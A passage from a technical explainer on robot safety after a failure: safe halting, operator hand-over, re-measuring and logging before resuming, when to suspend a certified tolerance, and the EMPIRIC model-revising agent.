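Rejecting every action can also be dangerous. Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee, and its contract requires it to stay 0.5 m away from a child. The child runs up to it and the robot halts. If it must then reject every action, it can't raise the cup out of reach or put it down. The halt should take control away from the planner but still allow a few verified movements, such as lowering a load or releasing pressure.

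The evidence for the two designs also differs. Yu and colleagues measured their response in thousands of simulated runs. Obi and colleagues also tested their contracts on a real robot, but reported those results only qualitatively, so it isn't clear how often the halts prevented harm or interrupted useful work.

A person can take over only if the robot can wait safely. Nobody can read a message and move the arm in the 0.67 s before the cup is too far off course, so the robot must first hold its position or retreat. The person then needs to know what happened. Auriga's stop report, which gives the error, a camera image and a list of unfinished movements, is a good model.

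Deciding when to call an operator is also difficult. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes intervention triggered by uncertainty as immature. A robot that calls for every small error will exhaust its operator, who may start approving requests without looking. If it calls only when its own uncertainty is high, it won't call in cases like the Cruise collision.

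### Before the robot moves again

Four things should be in place before the robot resumes.

The first step is to measure again. The position recorded at the time of the alarm may be out of date, because the arm kept moving as it came to a stop and the object may have moved too. AutoLab takes new marker readings after every correction instead of assuming that the correction worked. If the sensor may be faulty, the new reading should come from a different one.

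The record should also include the cause of the deviation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a missed grasp is an outcome, not a cause. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the robot may have moved too late. Each needs a different repair, and the observations in "What agreement and disagreement show" can help distinguish them. If the cause remains unknown, the record should list it as unknown, and the robot should resume only at a speed and force that are safe for every plausible cause.

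Someone must save a record of the failure before a new attempt changes the scene or overwrites the log. The record should contain the prediction, the commands, the measurements, the tolerance, the camera images and the software version. Obi and colleagues save the time, the action and the exact condition that failed. Without such a record, an engineer can't tell whether a second failure has the same cause as the first.

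Finally, the robot needs permission from an authorized person to resume. For a 0.209 m correction on an empty floor, the designer can give that permission in advance by setting limits on the size and number of corrections. After contact with a person, it should come from an operator who can see the robot and its surroundings. The policy that made the failed movement shouldn't approve its own restart. IEC 60204-1 similarly requires a separate command to restart a machine after its emergency stop is reset.

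### Should an exceedance suspend the certificate?

A certified tolerance holds only under stated assumptions. Whether anyone can still rely on it after an exceedance depends on how the engineer certified it.

If the certificate rests on a proof, it should be suspended, because the exceedance shows that at least one assumption was false and the next descent relies on the same assumptions. For the cup, the engineer could recheck them as follows:

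- compare the cup's starting position with an external camera;
- lower an empty gripper several times to see how fast it drifts;
- check the timestamps for late commands or readings;
- hold the arm at a known reference point to test its position sensors;
- repeat a recorded movement to test the model.

The suspension could be short if the cause was a single accident, such as someone bumping the table. The assumption about disturbances was then false for that descent but may be true for the next thousand. But the bump also shows that people can reach the table, so the engineer should either keep them away or allow for larger disturbances in the proof.

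A more practical objection is that suspensions cost money, which gives operators a reason to loosen tolerances or ignore alarms. Limiting the suspension to movements that rely on the doubtful assumption reduces this pressure. For example, if the doubt is about how the arm handles heavy cups, the robot can keep moving light ones. Similarly, the FAA allows a flight simulator with a faulty part to stay in use, except for manoeuvres that need that part.

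A certificate based on recorded runs needs a different rule, because some exceedances are expected. Suspending the certificate after each one would stop work needlessly. The engineer should instead count exceedances and suspend the certificate when there are too many to be explained by chance.

Suppose the tolerance is the 95th smallest score from 99 recorded descents. If conditions haven't changed, 5 of the next 100 descents will exceed it on average. The chance that ten or more will exceed it is about 8%, partly because the recorded descents may have been unusually smooth. The chance of fifteen or more is less than 1%. Ten exceedances would therefore justify a closer look, and fifteen a suspension.

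Counting exceedances matters only for the certificate. The robot must still stop if a single descent exceeds the ceiling from the stopping calculation, however many exceedances the statistics allow.

After the recheck, the engineer may find that the robot is working properly and the model is wrong. Revising the model keeps the tolerance useful. Raising the tolerance until the alarms stop would be easier, but it would also hide real faults.

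### Revising the model

In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that revises its model when a prediction fails. It starts with an ordinary physics simulator, which can predict how solid objects move but may not model glue, wind or heating. The agent writes code for the missing effects and uses recorded actions and observations to estimate unknown quantities, such as how long a glue takes to set.

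Before carrying out a plan, the agent states what should be true after each step. Suppose it expects two glued blocks to rise together, but they separate. The software samples many possible states and parameter values that fit its observations. If the blocks are attached in fewer than half of these samples, the software counts the prediction as failed and normally stops the plan. The agent can then make a new plan, run an experiment, re-estimate the unknown quantities or change the code.

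The last two repair different faults. If the glue sets more slowly than the model predicts, the agent only needs to re-estimate the setting time. If the model doesn't include setting time at all, no parameter value can account for why blocks that looked the same stayed together in one lift and separated in another. The agent then has to add a timer to the model that tracks how long the blocks have been touching.

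In simulation, EMPIRIC solved every task in all 25 runs across five kinds of problem, while three other agents each succeeded in 14 to 16 runs. Keeping track of uncertainty mattered most when a mistake was permanent. In one problem, the agent releases balloons to lift a box, and a balloon that hits the ceiling bursts. Full EMPIRIC solved all five runs of this problem, while a version without explicit uncertainty solved three. In one failed run, that version acted on a prediction of 15 mm of clearance, although its earlier predictions had been off by more than that. Full EMPIRIC used its past prediction errors to reject such a narrow margin.

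On a real robot, the agent used two gusts from a fan to estimate the wind's force and the masses of two dominoes. It then predicted that one domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and measured 9.9 cm. This is a single example, and the close match is partly luck, since the prediction's uncertainty was much larger than the 0.2 cm error.

Revising the model is too slow to do during a movement. The median EMPIRIC run took 107 minutes and 424 simulated trials, so a robot first needs another way to make itself safe. A revised model also needs testing on new runs before anyone uses it to certify a tolerance, because code that the agent has edited to explain a failed lift will reproduce that lift even if it gives wrong predictions for the next one.
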